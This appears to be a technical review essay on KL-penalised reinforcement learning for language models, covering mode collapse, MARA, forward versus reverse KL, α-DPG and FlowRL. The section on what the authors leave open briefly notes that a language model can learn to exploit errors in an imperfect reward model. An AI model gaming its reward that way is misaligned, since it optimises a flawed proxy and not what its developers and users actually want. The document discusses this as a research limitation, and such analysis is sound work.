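The adversary can lower some rewards a lot only if it raises others or if the base model rarely produces those outputs. The most damaging choice is Δ(x) = β log(q(x)/π₀(x)), which leaves the agent with the reward r′(x). J(q) is therefore the lowest expected reward that q can get under any change the adversary is allowed to make. At β = 0.45, the adversary's best response to the tilted distribution is to lower the reward of correct outputs from 1 to 0.73 and raise that of wrong outputs from 0 to 0.73.

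This result answers the objection that r′ has no motivation, because an agent that doesn't fully trust its reward has reason to plan for the worst case. The answer is convincing when the reward is a model trained on human preferences, which will be wrong in places. It is less convincing when a reliable program checks the model's outputs, because there is little uncertainty about the reward. The adversary's limits also look tailored to produce the KL penalty, but the Bayesian reading needs the same sort of assumption, that the likelihood is proportional to exp(r(x)/β).

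In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) study objectives that are curved functions of how often an agent takes each action in each state, such as entropy and KL divergence. They prove that for some of these objectives, no fixed reward has the same set of optimal policies. This is because every fixed reward has at least one optimal policy that never randomises, and maximising entropy requires randomising.

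They then show that a standard reward-maximising algorithm can solve such problems if the reward keeps changing. Suppose the target is an even split between two outputs, and the agent has so far produced the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. Each output's reward is the log of the ratio of its target share to its share so far, which gives −0.18 for the first and +0.22 for the second. The agent therefore produces the second output until its share reaches 50%. Over many rounds the shares approach 50% each, even though the agent maximises a reward at every step. However, the even split comes from averaging all the policies, so using it requires keeping them all and picking one at random, which is awkward when each is a large language model.

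Korbak and colleagues are right that a fixed reward can't do what the KL penalty does. Their stronger conclusion, that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning, follows only if reinforcement learning excludes regularised methods. The equation J(q) = β[log Z − KL(q||p_β)] fits both readings of fine-tuning, as reward maximisation and as divergence minimisation, equally well. The divergence reading has a practical advantage because it shows developers what distribution training is aiming at, which isn't obvious from the formula for J.

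The Bayesian reading also assumes that the base model is a suitable prior, which the algebra doesn't require. A prior normally represents what someone believes, but a base model represents how often people write various things. The posterior therefore gives the probability of each text, given that it was judged good and assuming it came from the same source as the training data. This suits a model meant to imitate or predict human writing. For a model meant to take the best action, the base model's distribution is at most a helpful starting point.

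### What the authors leave open

Korbak and colleagues call their proposal preliminary. It takes the reward as given, although reward models are imperfect stand-ins for what people want, and a language model can learn to exploit their errors. The people who supply the preferences also often disagree. Annotators agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time in the two studies the paper cites on this. The theory does not by itself protect against these problems, because a Bayesian update on poor evidence is still a correct update.

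They also admit that the theory gave little help with practical choices such as the value of β. Dymetman's formula has since partly addressed this, but only when rewards are right-or-wrong and someone can estimate how often the base model is right.

The last limitation is an observation that the theory didn't explain. Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that, as training goes on, the expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. The tilted distributions do show this pattern in one simple case. If the rewards of the base model's outputs follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, tilting raises the average reward by σ²/β and produces a divergence of σ²/(2β²), so that

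gain in reward = σ √(2 KL(p_β||π₀))

However, this compares the end points for different values of β. Bai and colleagues measured a model during training towards a single end point, and the Bayesian argument does not imply that training must pass through the other tilted distributions on the way.

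## Why training with a KL penalty can still collapse

Models trained with a KL penalty often lose variety, although Korbak and colleagues argued that the penalty preserves it by giving the model a whole distribution to match. Sometimes the target distribution is concentrated on a few outputs, so even a model that matched it perfectly would have collapsed. In other cases the target is spread over many outputs, but the trained model doesn't match it.

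### Variety lost under a penalty

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023 preprint, 2024 conference paper) drew attention to the problem. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) cites it among the evidence that reinforcement learning improves a model's outputs but reduces their diversity.

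They also tested a very simple case of their own. They asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random whole number, either 1 or 2, and rewarded any correctly formatted answer with 1 and anything else with 0. They trained the model with several random seeds and with KL penalties ranging from β = 0.001 to β = 0.03. In all but one run, the model ended up giving the same number every time. This was usually 1, which the base model already favoured.

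Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, measured the loss after training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a reverse KL penalty to write SQL database queries. On Bird, the test that matches the training data, single-answer accuracy rose from 42.4% to 60.0%, but pass@16 fell from 75.0% to 71.8%. On Spider, a test from other domains, single-answer accuracy stayed at 71.0% while pass@16 fell from 93.2% to 80.6%.

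Training doesn't always reduce coverage. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, trained three Qwen3 base models on mathematics. In their main comparison, every run that didn't crash ended with a higher pass@16 than its base model on all six tests, with or without a penalty. But sixteen attempts may be too few to reveal lost coverage in such models. Before training, the smallest solved only 13% of the AIME 2024 problems within 16 attempts, so a gain in precision could easily hide the loss of some rare solutions.

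### When the target is concentrated

Let x and y be two outputs. Dividing their probabilities under the tilted distribution cancels the constant Z and leaves

p_β(x)/p_β(y) = π₀(x)/π₀(y) × exp((r(x) − r(y))/β)

GX-Chen and colleagues base their argument on this ratio, which can be computed from the rewards and the base model's probabilities. Suppose the base model is equally likely to write either of two stories, and their rewards are 0.9 and 0.8. At β = 0.01, the first story is e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely as the second under the target distribution. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, it is about 3 × 10⁴³ times as likely.

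At β = 0.01, a reward gap of 0.007 makes one story twice as likely as the other. A reward model could easily score two equally good stories that far apart. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of the same weight doesn't help, because the exponential factor is the same.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL-penalised optimum gives every action a non-zero probability if the base model does, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but a non-zero probability can be as small as one in 22,000. If a model writes a different story only once in 22,000 times, someone who asks for ten stories will almost certainly get the same one ten times.

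With right-or-wrong rewards, any two correct outputs have the same reward, so the exponential factor is 1 and the target keeps the base model's ratio between them, as in the earlier five-output example. If one valid proof is 100 times as likely as another under the base model, it is also 100 times as likely under the target, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as another way the target can be concentrated.

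That description is debatable, because the target keeps all of the base model's variety among correct proofs. GX-Chen and colleagues count a target as diverse only if every high-reward output has a high probability. The filtered distribution, which Dymetman regards as the ideal, fails that test whenever the base model strongly prefers some correct answers to others. Which standard is better depends on why the other answers are rare, since a rare proof may be original or clumsy.

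GRPO's way of scoring answers doesn't change this conclusion. Yao and colleagues show that dividing each advantage by the spread of rewards in its group makes GRPO in effect maximise 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate p. This quantity still depends only on p, the total probability of correct answers. The penalty alone determines how that total is divided among the correct answers, and an exact reverse KL penalty divides it in the base model's proportions.

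In the experiment with 1 and 2, training therefore reduced diversity more than matching the target would have. Both numbers earned the same reward, so the target kept the base model's ratio between them. Unless the base model almost never answered 2, a model that matched the target would still have given both. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, but some did not, even though the target never favours the less likely number. Chance and training dynamics must have played a part, as they did in the toy problem where Lochab and colleagues trained without a penalty.

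When outputs differ in both reward and base probability, β decides which of them wins. Two outputs are equally likely under the target if

r(y) − r(x) = β(log π₀(x) − log π₀(y))

In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, one good output has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the base model, and another has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. After optimal training, the two are equally likely if β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. Lowering β from there favours the output with the higher reward, while raising it favours the one that was more likely under the base model. Neither is more than twice as likely as the other while β is between about 0.10 and 0.21, but at β = 0.01 the higher-reward output is about 10 billion times as likely. With many good outputs, there may be no β that makes them all similarly likely.

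Combining the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight η gives a target proportional to

π₀(x)^(β/(β+η)) × exp(r(x)/(β+η))

With η = β, a probability ratio of 100 to 1 between two equally rewarded proofs shrinks to 10 to 1. But the bonus flattens all of the base model's preferences in this way, including its preference for coherent text over gibberish.

Sinha and colleagues also say that a KL penalty only opposes the pressure towards collapse and needs careful tuning. They propose dividing each reward by the outcome's probability, so that the penalty only has to balance the base model against a distribution proportional to reward.

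### Changing the target with MARA

GX-Chen and colleagues propose adjusting the rewards until all good outputs are equally likely under the target. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), needs a threshold τ for what counts as good. Among the good outputs, it picks the one with the highest base probability as an anchor, z. Every output with r(x) ≥ τ then gets the reward

r̄(x) = r(z) + β(log π₀(z) − log π₀(x))

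Other outputs keep their original rewards. Multiplying π₀(x) by exp(r̄(x)/β) gives π₀(z) exp(r(z)/β), which is the same for every good output.

In Dymetman's five-output example, the first three outputs are correct. At β = 0.45, the ordinary target is (0.180, 0.397, 0.325, 0.049, 0.049). MARA uses the second output as the anchor and raises the reward of the first from 1 to 1.35 and that of the third from 1 to 1.09. The target becomes (0.308, 0.308, 0.308, 0.038, 0.038), which gives the three correct outputs equal probability and raises their total share from 90% to 92%.

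MARA chooses the anchor from each batch of sampled outputs, so it doesn't need an extra model or a measure of how different two outputs are. If the range of rewards is unknown, the threshold can be a high percentile of the rewards in the batch.

For a good output, the adjusted reward minus the KL penalty is r(z) + β log π₀(z) − β log q(x). Only the last term varies among good outputs, so for these MARA in effect replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. This removes the base model's bias towards familiar answers, but also its preference for well-written ones. If a checker tests only the final result, a proof padded with nonsense gets the same weight as a clear one, and there are far more ways to pad a proof than to write it well. A model that matched the MARA target exactly would therefore produce mostly padded proofs. A fluent model rarely samples padded proofs, which probably protects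 it during a short training run.

On the task with 1 and 2, the model in many MARA runs learned to give each number about half the time while still formatting its answers correctly. GX-Chen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 real chat prompts, using a reward model to score the answers. They tested the trained models on other prompts, generating ten answers to each and scoring them with a different reward model. The table also gives the average number of distinct kinds of answer among the ten and a measure of how far the answers differ in meaning. RLOO is the reinforcement learning method they modified.

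| Model | Reward in training | Reward in test | Distinct kinds of answer | Difference in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA improved the test reward without reducing the number of distinct answers. With the reverse penalty, its lead over RLOO in distinct answers is 0.26, but the standard errors of the two averages are 0.23 and 0.24, so the lead may be due to chance. MARA's lead is clearer with the forward penalty. Neither version restored the base model's variety of meaning.

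In a drug-design task, REINVENT with MARA found 4% to 12% more distinct high-scoring molecules in 10,000 evaluations than REINVENT alone, depending on the reward function and the quality threshold. These figures are averages over five runs at the standard setting. At the stricter threshold for one reward function, REINVENT averaged 1,235 molecules with MARA and 1,098 without it. But REINVENT alone found 1,488 at another setting, more than it found with MARA at any setting, so this part of the evidence is weak.

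### When the model can't match the target

A better target helps only if the model can get close to it. Dymetman's argument is about right-or-wrong rewards. With these rewards, a small β brings the target close to the filtered distribution, p*, which has plenty of variety if the base model does.

We can't train a policy directly towards the filtered distribution by minimising reverse KL, because reverse KL is infinite whenever the policy can produce something the target rules out. A language model gives every token some probability, so it also gives every wrong text some probability. The divergence is infinite whether a model is wrong once in a billion attempts or nearly always, so we can't use it to tell which model is better.

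A positive β avoids the infinity by leaving wrong outputs a little probability in the target. Dymetman proves that the forward KL from the filtered distribution to the tilted one is

KL(p*||p_β) = log(1 + ((1 − A)/A) exp(−1/β))

where A is the base model's share of correct outputs. With A = 0.5, this is 0.10 at β = 0.45 and 0.00005 at β = 0.1. The reverse KL from the tilted distribution to the filtered one stays infinite however small β becomes.

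The trouble begins when the model can't represent that target and has to settle for something else. For two imperfect policies q and q′, with shares μ and μ′ of correct outputs,

KL(q||p_β) − KL(q′||p_β) = KL(q||π₀) − KL(q′||π₀) − (μ − μ′)/β

A small β magnifies the difference in accuracy between two candidates but not the difference in their closeness to the base model. Of Dymetman's two candidates from earlier, one keeps nearly the right spread but is correct only 93% of the time, and the other puts 88% of its probability on a single output and is correct 98% of the time. Their divergences from the base model are 0.44 and 1.22, respectively. The collapsed candidate is closer to the target when the accuracy difference divided by β, 0.05/β, exceeds the divergence difference of 0.78, which means β is below about 0.064.

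Dymetman then argues that the highly accurate policies a language model can learn tend to be collapsed. The model can memorise one correct text by learning a single next token at each position, but to match the filtered distribution it has to set the right probabilities at every branching point, and these can depend on which continuations will turn out correct. Dymetman cites earlier work proving that, for some simple checkers, no standard autoregressive model (one that writes token by token) can match the filtered distribution.

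### The 27-sequence experiment

Dymetman tests the argument on a problem small enough to compute exactly. Each sequence has three tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of three, so there are 27 possible sequences. The nine whose first and last tokens match count as correct. The base model produces a correct sequence about 35% of the time. The policy is a bigram model, in which the probability of each token depends only on the token before it. The last token therefore can't depend directly on the first, so the policy can't match the filtered distribution.

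Dymetman started from the base model and followed the exact gradient of the KL-penalised objective at different values of β.

| β | Entropy | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 18 others |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The policy's entropy fell from about 3.1 near the base model to 0.04, while the filtered distribution has an entropy of about 2.0. Dymetman also measured total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. At small β, the policy's distance from the filtered distribution was about 0.67, although another bigram policy had a distance of 0.37. Other randomly drawn base models gave similar results.

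The limits of bigram models explain only part of this collapse. A bigram policy that never makes a mistake can produce at most three of the nine correct sequences, because each middle token must always lead to the same last token and can therefore follow only one first token. It can produce three by copying the previous token each time, which gives 000, 111 and 222. If it kept these in the base model's proportions, it would have an entropy of about 0.9 and a distance of about 0.49 from the filtered distribution. It would be as accurate as a policy that always gives 000 and closer to the base model, so it would score higher on the KL-penalised objective at every positive β.

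So the final step, from three sequences to one, results from the path training took. At β = 0.01, keeping all three raises the objective by only about 0.004, so the gradient favours it only weakly. Dymetman reports a similar effect in a model that, unlike this one, conditions on both earlier tokens and can represent the filtered distribution. Starting from the base model with a small β, it still collapsed, because the steep early gains in accuracy drew it towards a single sequence. Starting from a solution found at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, which suggests lowering β gradually.

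Better coverage also lowers accuracy here. The bigram policy with the smallest forward KL from the filtered distribution is correct only 39% of the time, barely more often than the base model. The policy with a distance of 0.37 must be correct at least 63% of the time, since all its errors count towards the distance, but it is still less accurate than the collapsed ones. A user who can check the answers may gladly accept more errors in return for variety, but one who has to rely on a single answer would prefer 000.

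### Reversing the penalty

With the usual penalty, KL(q||π₀), training minimises a reverse KL between the policy and its target. This allows the collapse described above, because reverse KL tolerates missing parts of a distribution. The penalty itself is a different reverse KL, between the policy and the base model. Replacing it with a forward KL changes the target but doesn't turn training into the minimisation of a forward KL.

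The new objective is E[r(x)] − β KL(π₀||q). Only two parts of it depend on q, which leaves

∑ q(x) r(x) + β ∑ π₀(x) log q(x)

to maximise, subject to the probabilities summing to one. At the optimum, a little extra probability must be worth the same wherever it goes. Differentiating with respect to q(x) gives

r(x) + β π₀(x)/q(x) = Λ

for some constant Λ, and therefore

q(x) = β π₀(x)/(Λ − r(x))

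Λ is the value above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that maximising this objective isn't equivalent to minimising the forward KL from any fixed target, except in trivial cases such as a constant reward.

They conclude that coverage depends mainly on β, the rewards and the base probabilities, and much less on the direction of the penalty. The formula supports this when rewards are equal, because two correct outputs then have the same denominator, and the ratio of their probabilities is again the same as in the base model.

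The direction of the KL penalty matters more when rewards are unequal. If the two stories have equal base probabilities and rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, then at β = 0.01 the better story is 20 times as likely as the other under the forward penalty and 22,000 times as likely under the reverse penalty. Part of this difference is due to scale, since a reverse penalty with β = 0.033 would also give a factor of 20. But the forward penalty also limits how far an output's probability can fall. Since Λ exceeds the highest reward by at most β, an output whose reward is g below the highest keeps at least β/(β + g) of its base probability. At β = 0.01, this is about 1% for an output whose reward is a full point below the highest.

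That floor applies to bad outputs as well as good ones. If the base model is right half the time and β is 0.45, the optimal policy is right 82% of the time under a forward KL penalty and 90% of the time under a reverse KL penalty.

### Which penalty the software applies

Many training runs that supposedly use a reverse KL penalty don't apply one. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, trace the error to a popular estimator of the reverse KL,

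log(q(x)/π₀(x)) + π₀(x)/q(x) − 1

averaged over outputs sampled from q. The average is correct, but common implementations, including GRPO's, differentiate this expression without accounting for how q affects which outputs the model samples. The gradient of the first term then averages to zero. The gradient of the second averages to −∑ π₀(x) ∇log q(x), which is the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π₀||q). In a small test, a policy trained this way duly converged to β π₀(x)/(Λ − r(x)) instead of the tilted distribution.

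The software applies the estimator separately to each token in texts that the current model wrote. Tang and Munos show that the result isn't the full gradient of either KL divergence between the distributions over whole texts.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared several versions of the KL penalty by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics. The correct version subtracts the plain log-ratio from the reward. Differentiating the plain log-ratio directly, which should have no effect on average, made some runs unstable. GRPO's version trained stably, but the correct version produced models that were more accurate on mathematics and college science questions. The researchers measured accuracy but not variety, so their results don't show which version preserves more solutions.

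### Li and colleagues against Yao and colleagues

Li and colleagues blame the reverse KL penalty for the loss of coverage and use a forward KL instead. Before training, they sample eight answers to each problem from the base model and set aside the problems that it solves at least six times. On these problems, training only keeps the model's forward KL from the base model low, by raising the probability of the base model's correct answers. The remaining problems have no penalty. The table shows results, as percentages, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on SQL. The last column averages six mathematics tests, with 8 to 64 attempts per problem.

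| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL on solved problems | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

The two directions of KL did equally well on Bird, but the forward version did better on Spider and mathematics, which the models hadn't trained on. This advantage looks more like protection against forgetting than against collapse in the range of answers to a given problem. Li and colleagues compare the forward term to rehearsal, because the model keeps training on answers it could already give.

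The comparison doesn't isolate the direction of the KL either, because the forward version also applies the penalty to only some problems. Which problems were penalised had a large effect in tests of a related version that uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative to KL. When both the penalty and the reward covered every problem, pass@16 reached 76.6% on Bird and 90.3% on Spider, but single-answer accuracy on Bird was 57.4%, lower than with GRPO.

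When Llama was trained on mathematics instead, its average over seven tests fell from 55.1% to 49.6% with the reverse penalty and to 54.4% with the forward penalty. The stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with every method, from 65.4% to 68.0% with the reverse penalty and to 70.4% with the forward penalty. But its pass@64 on AIME 2025 fell from 56.7% to 40.0% with the reverse penalty and to 50.0% with the forward penalty.

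Yao and colleagues found the opposite ranking. They point out that an early token affects the penalties on all later ones, which the usual GRPO code ignores. Their method adds these future penalties to each token's score. In one comparison on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the method averaged a pass@16 of 52.4% over six mathematics tests with reverse KL, against 47.8% with forward KL. Reverse KL scored higher on five tests but lower on AIME 2025, at 11.8% against 18.9%. Subtracting a rough estimate of the average penalty cut its overall lead to 1.5 points, so this implementation detail mattered about as much as the direction of the KL.

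Yao and colleagues suggest that the forward KL kept the model more random than was useful for mathematics. Another likely reason is that the two papers compute the forward KL on answers from different models. Li and colleagues use the base model's answers, so training keeps including solutions the trained model might otherwise drop. Yao and colleagues use the trained model's own answers. Once that model has almost stopped producing a solution, the solution hardly ever appears in the sample, and the penalty can do little to bring it back. The tests also differ, since Li and colleagues found their largest differences on tasks outside the training data, while Yao and colleagues trained and tested on mathematics. The two results are compatible, and neither establishes that one direction is better in general.

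### What survives of the 2022 claim

Korbak and colleagues were right about the target when rewards are right-or-wrong and the penalty is an exact reverse KL. Tilting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β) on every problem the base model can solve, so a model that matched the target would have a higher pass@k than the base model for every k. If a penalised model's pass@k falls below the base model's on its training problems, the target can't be the cause. On new problems, poor generalisation may also cause the fall, because the objective covers only the training problems.

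The claim that minimising a divergence avoids collapse is much weaker for graded rewards. With these rewards, a small weight β on the KL penalty produces a target distribution with almost no variety, so a model that matches the target perfectly will collapse. Minimising a divergence avoids collapse only if the target is spread out, the model can represent a close approximation to it, and training finds that approximation.

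GX-Chen and colleagues nonetheless agree with the 2022 paper that KL-penalised reinforcement learning matches distributions. Developers can diagnose a collapse by comparing the ratio of two texts' probabilities under the trained model with the same ratio under the tilted distribution. If the ratios match and one text has nearly disappeared, the developer needs a different reward, β or base model. If two equally rewarded texts were equally likely under the base model and one is now a thousand times as likely as the other, the problem is that the trained model approximates the tilted distribution poorly.

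## Reaching the target with other divergences and by sampling

The filtered distribution is easy to write down. Let b(x) be 1 if a checker accepts the text x and 0 if it doesn't. Then

p(x) = P(x)/Z, where P(x) = π₀(x) b(x)

We can compute P(x) for a given text by running the base model to get its probability and then running the checker. Generating new texts with the right probabilities is much harder, because each token's probability depends on which of its continuations will pass the checker, and there are too many to list. Z, the share of the base model's texts that pass, is also unknown at the start.

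A developer can train a new model to approximate p, or keep the base model and do extra computation each time it generates a text.

### Distributional policy gradients

Distributional policy gradients train a policy q towards p using only texts that q itself produces. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw some texts from q.
2. Compute the ratio P(x)/q(x) for each text.
3. Average the ratios to estimate Z. This works because E[P(x)/q(x)] = ∑ q(x) P(x)/q(x) = ∑ P(x) = Z.
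4. Divide each ratio by the estimate to get the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), and push the log-probability of x up or down in proportion to w(x) − 1.

On average, this update follows the gradient that lowers the forward KL.

In Dymetman's five-output example, the target is (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0). If the policy has collapsed to (0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01), the weights are 4, 8.8, 0.41, 0 and 0. Training then raises the probability of the first two outputs. It lowers the probability of the third, even though that output is correct, because the policy already produces it too often. A right-or-wrong reward would be the same for all three.

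The example also shows why this kind of training is noisy. If each batch has four samples, there is a 60% chance that all four are the third output. Every ratio is then 0.18/0.88, so the estimate of Z is 0.20 instead of 0.50, every weight is 1, and the policy doesn't change. Most of the correction has to come from the minority of batches that contain a neglected output.

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, used a more cautious version with OpenAI's early language model GPT-2. They drew samples from a frozen copy of the policy, and replaced the copy only when they estimated that the trained policy had moved closer to the target. They also defined the target more generally, as the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the base model among all those whose averages have the required values. This gives the filtered distribution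 if every text must pass a test, and a tilted one if only a share of the texts must have some feature.

Only 7.4% of the biographies one of their models wrote were about women. To reach 50%, the target has to make each biography of a woman about 12.5 times as likely relative to the others. Training raised the share to about 36%. Meeting two requirements at once was harder. When the target also required every biography to be about a scientist, training raised the share about scientists from 1.2% to 74.7%, and 28.8% of the biographies were about women.

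Khalifa and colleagues also compared matching a distribution with maximising a reward. They wanted GPT-2 to write very positive texts, and used the same P(x) as the target to match and as the reward to maximise. In 10,000 samples, the reward maximiser wrote "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" every time. A model trained with an ordinary reward and a KL penalty wrote that sentence 4,418 times and another one 3,560 times. The examples they print from the distribution-matching model each occurred once. But across 17 such constraints, distribution matching still hadn't reached full compliance when training stopped. Khalifa and colleagues remark that full compliance is trivial if variety doesn't matter, because the model can repeat one suitable sentence.

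### Other divergences

The same procedure works for many divergences. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, start from any convex function f with f(1) = 0 and define

D(q||p) = ∑ p(x) f(q(x)/p(x))

They prove that its gradient is E[f′(q(x)/p(x)) ∇log q(x)], averaged over texts from the policy. Training therefore looks like reinforcement learning with −f′(q(x)/p(x)) in place of the reward, and changing the divergence changes only that formula. The table shows the formula's value, up to a constant, for three texts: one that the policy produces far too rarely, one that it produces somewhat too often, and one that the target almost rules out.

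| Divergence | Formula | p/q = 8.8 | p/q = 0.41 | p/q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | p/q | 8.8 | 0.41 | 0.001 |
| Reverse KL | log(p/q) | 2.2 | −0.9 | −6.9 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(1 + p/q) − log 2 | 1.6 | −0.35 | −0.69 |
| Total variation | +0.5 or −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Forward KL gives a huge bonus to a neglected output but hardly distinguishes a slightly overused output from a terrible one. Reverse KL penalises the terrible output severely. The Jensen–Shannon formula gives a mild bonus to the neglected output and a mild penalty to the terrible one.

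Go and colleagues compared the four divergences on 13 tasks, mostly with the smallest GPT-2. When the target was a tilt towards positive sentiment at β = 0.1, reverse KL training produced the most positive texts and the lowest entropy. It came closest to the target when measured by reverse KL, but did badly when measured by the other three. When the task was to include a particular word, forward KL training did worst, even when measured by forward KL. Go and colleagues suspect that its noisy weights caused this. Jensen–Shannon training usually balanced compliance and variety well.

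A further test used a target that the model could represent. Under reverse KL training, the model still lost a lot of entropy early on, but it then recovered and covered the rest of the target. This fits the view that reverse KL does lasting damage mainly when the model can't match its target, though Dymetman's small sequence model stayed collapsed even when it could match its target.

### From forward to reverse KL in one formula

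Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, put a dial between the two KL directions. Their method, α-DPG, uses the α-divergence

D_α(q||p) = [1 − ∑ q(x)^α p(x)^(1−α)] / (α(1 − α))

for α between 0 and 1. It tends to the forward KL as α → 0 and to the reverse KL as α → 1. The quantity that replaces the reward is

[(p(x)/q(x))^(1−α) − 1] / (1 − α)

The table shows (p/q)^(1−α), the part that varies between outputs, for the collapsed policy above. The exponent 1 − α determines how strongly this part depends on p/q.

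| Output | p/q | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second (correct, neglected) | 8.8 | 8.8 | 5.1 | 3.0 | 1.002 |
| Third (correct, overused) | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.999 |
| Fourth (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At α = 0.999, every correct output gets a reward of practically 1 and every wrong one gets 0. This is ordinary reward maximisation, which no longer favours the neglected answer. Unlike the reverse KL to the filtered distribution, the α-divergence stays finite for every α below 1, so developers can get very close to reverse KL without first softening the target.

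The formula also covers a popular and much simpler method, which samples answers from the base model, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest. Kruszewski and colleagues show that this minimises the forward KL too. But the method wastes many samples on hard problems, and the model can overfit to the fixed set of answers.

### The Lean experiment

Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG on proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. They started from a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover and a set of 10,000 solvable problems, and kept 200 for testing. The reward was 1 if Lean accepted the proof and 0 otherwise. They sampled 256 proofs for each test problem, so pass@256 is the share of test problems solved at least once. The table gives percentages.

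| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely correct proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 |
| Training on a pass@k reward | 55.9 | 87.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | 62.8 | 86.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 |
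| α-DPG, α = 0.995 | 72.0 | 82.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 |

GRPO without a penalty again starts well ahead of the base model, but falls behind by the time each has had 16 attempts at a problem. On one problem that Kruszewski and colleagues examined, GRPO wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts. Setting α near 1 gives about the same result as GRPO, as the formula predicts, and α = 0.25 gives the best coverage of all the methods they compared. The proofs at α = 0.25 also draw on a much wider range of earlier theorems than GRPO's.

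The lead in coverage is small, however. Of 200 test problems, the α = 0.25 model solved 177, the model trained on pass@k 175 and the base model 173. The lead over unpenalised GRPO, which solved 162, is much more convincing. Results also vary erratically between neighbouring settings. Pass@256 is 86.0% at α = 0.96 and 81.5% at α = 0.97, so a single row is weak evidence.

Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the lost variety to reverse KL, not to the target distribution. The experiment only partly supports this. The GRPO run that lost the most coverage had no KL penalty, so it had no tilted target. The run with a penalty, which in theory minimises a reverse KL, solved one more problem than the base model. Its low pass@1 suggests that it preserved variety partly by stopping far short of its target, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of a correct proof by about 22,000.

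The paper reports other limits. Training is unstable at α = 0.5 and below unless the weights are capped, and the cap applies to exactly the proofs that the policy most underrepresents. The experiments estimated Z from only four proofs per problem, although using 128 gave no clear improvement. All the evidence comes from one task and one base model. The paper suggests raising α gradually during training to see whether the early steps or the final objective causes the loss of variety, but it doesn't test this.

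### Flow networks and FlowRL

Generative flow networks approach the same problem by a different route. Their purpose is to generate objects, such as molecules, with probabilities proportional to a score R(x). Imagine water entering at the root of a branching pipe. The policy decides how the water divides at each branch, and training adjusts the branches until the amount reaching each end equals the score of the object there. The total inflow is Z. For texts, where only one sequence of tokens leads to each end, the condition is Z × q(x) = R(x), and training minimises the squared error

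(log Z + log q(x) − log R(x))²

A small extra network learns Z. If the error is zero for every text, the policy matches the target exactly.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, apply this to reasoning models. They say that they minimise a reverse KL, because they can sample from the policy but not from the target. Their introduction might suggest a forward KL, since it contrasts matching a whole distribution with the collapse of ordinary reinforcement learning. But if the texts come from the policy, the gradient of the squared error is 2E[(log Z + log q(x) − log R(x)) ∇log q(x)], which is twice the gradient of the reverse KL. Their target is the base model multiplied by an exponential of the reward, as in KL-penalised reinforcement learning, with a temperature of 1/15.

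For long answers, they divide the log-probabilities by the length of the answer to keep the gradients manageable, and they reweight samples that came from a slightly outdated policy. Dividing by the length changes the target, because the error is now zero when log(q(x)/π₀(x)) equals the reward term multiplied by the length. Correct answers of different lengths therefore no longer have the same relative probabilities as under the base model.

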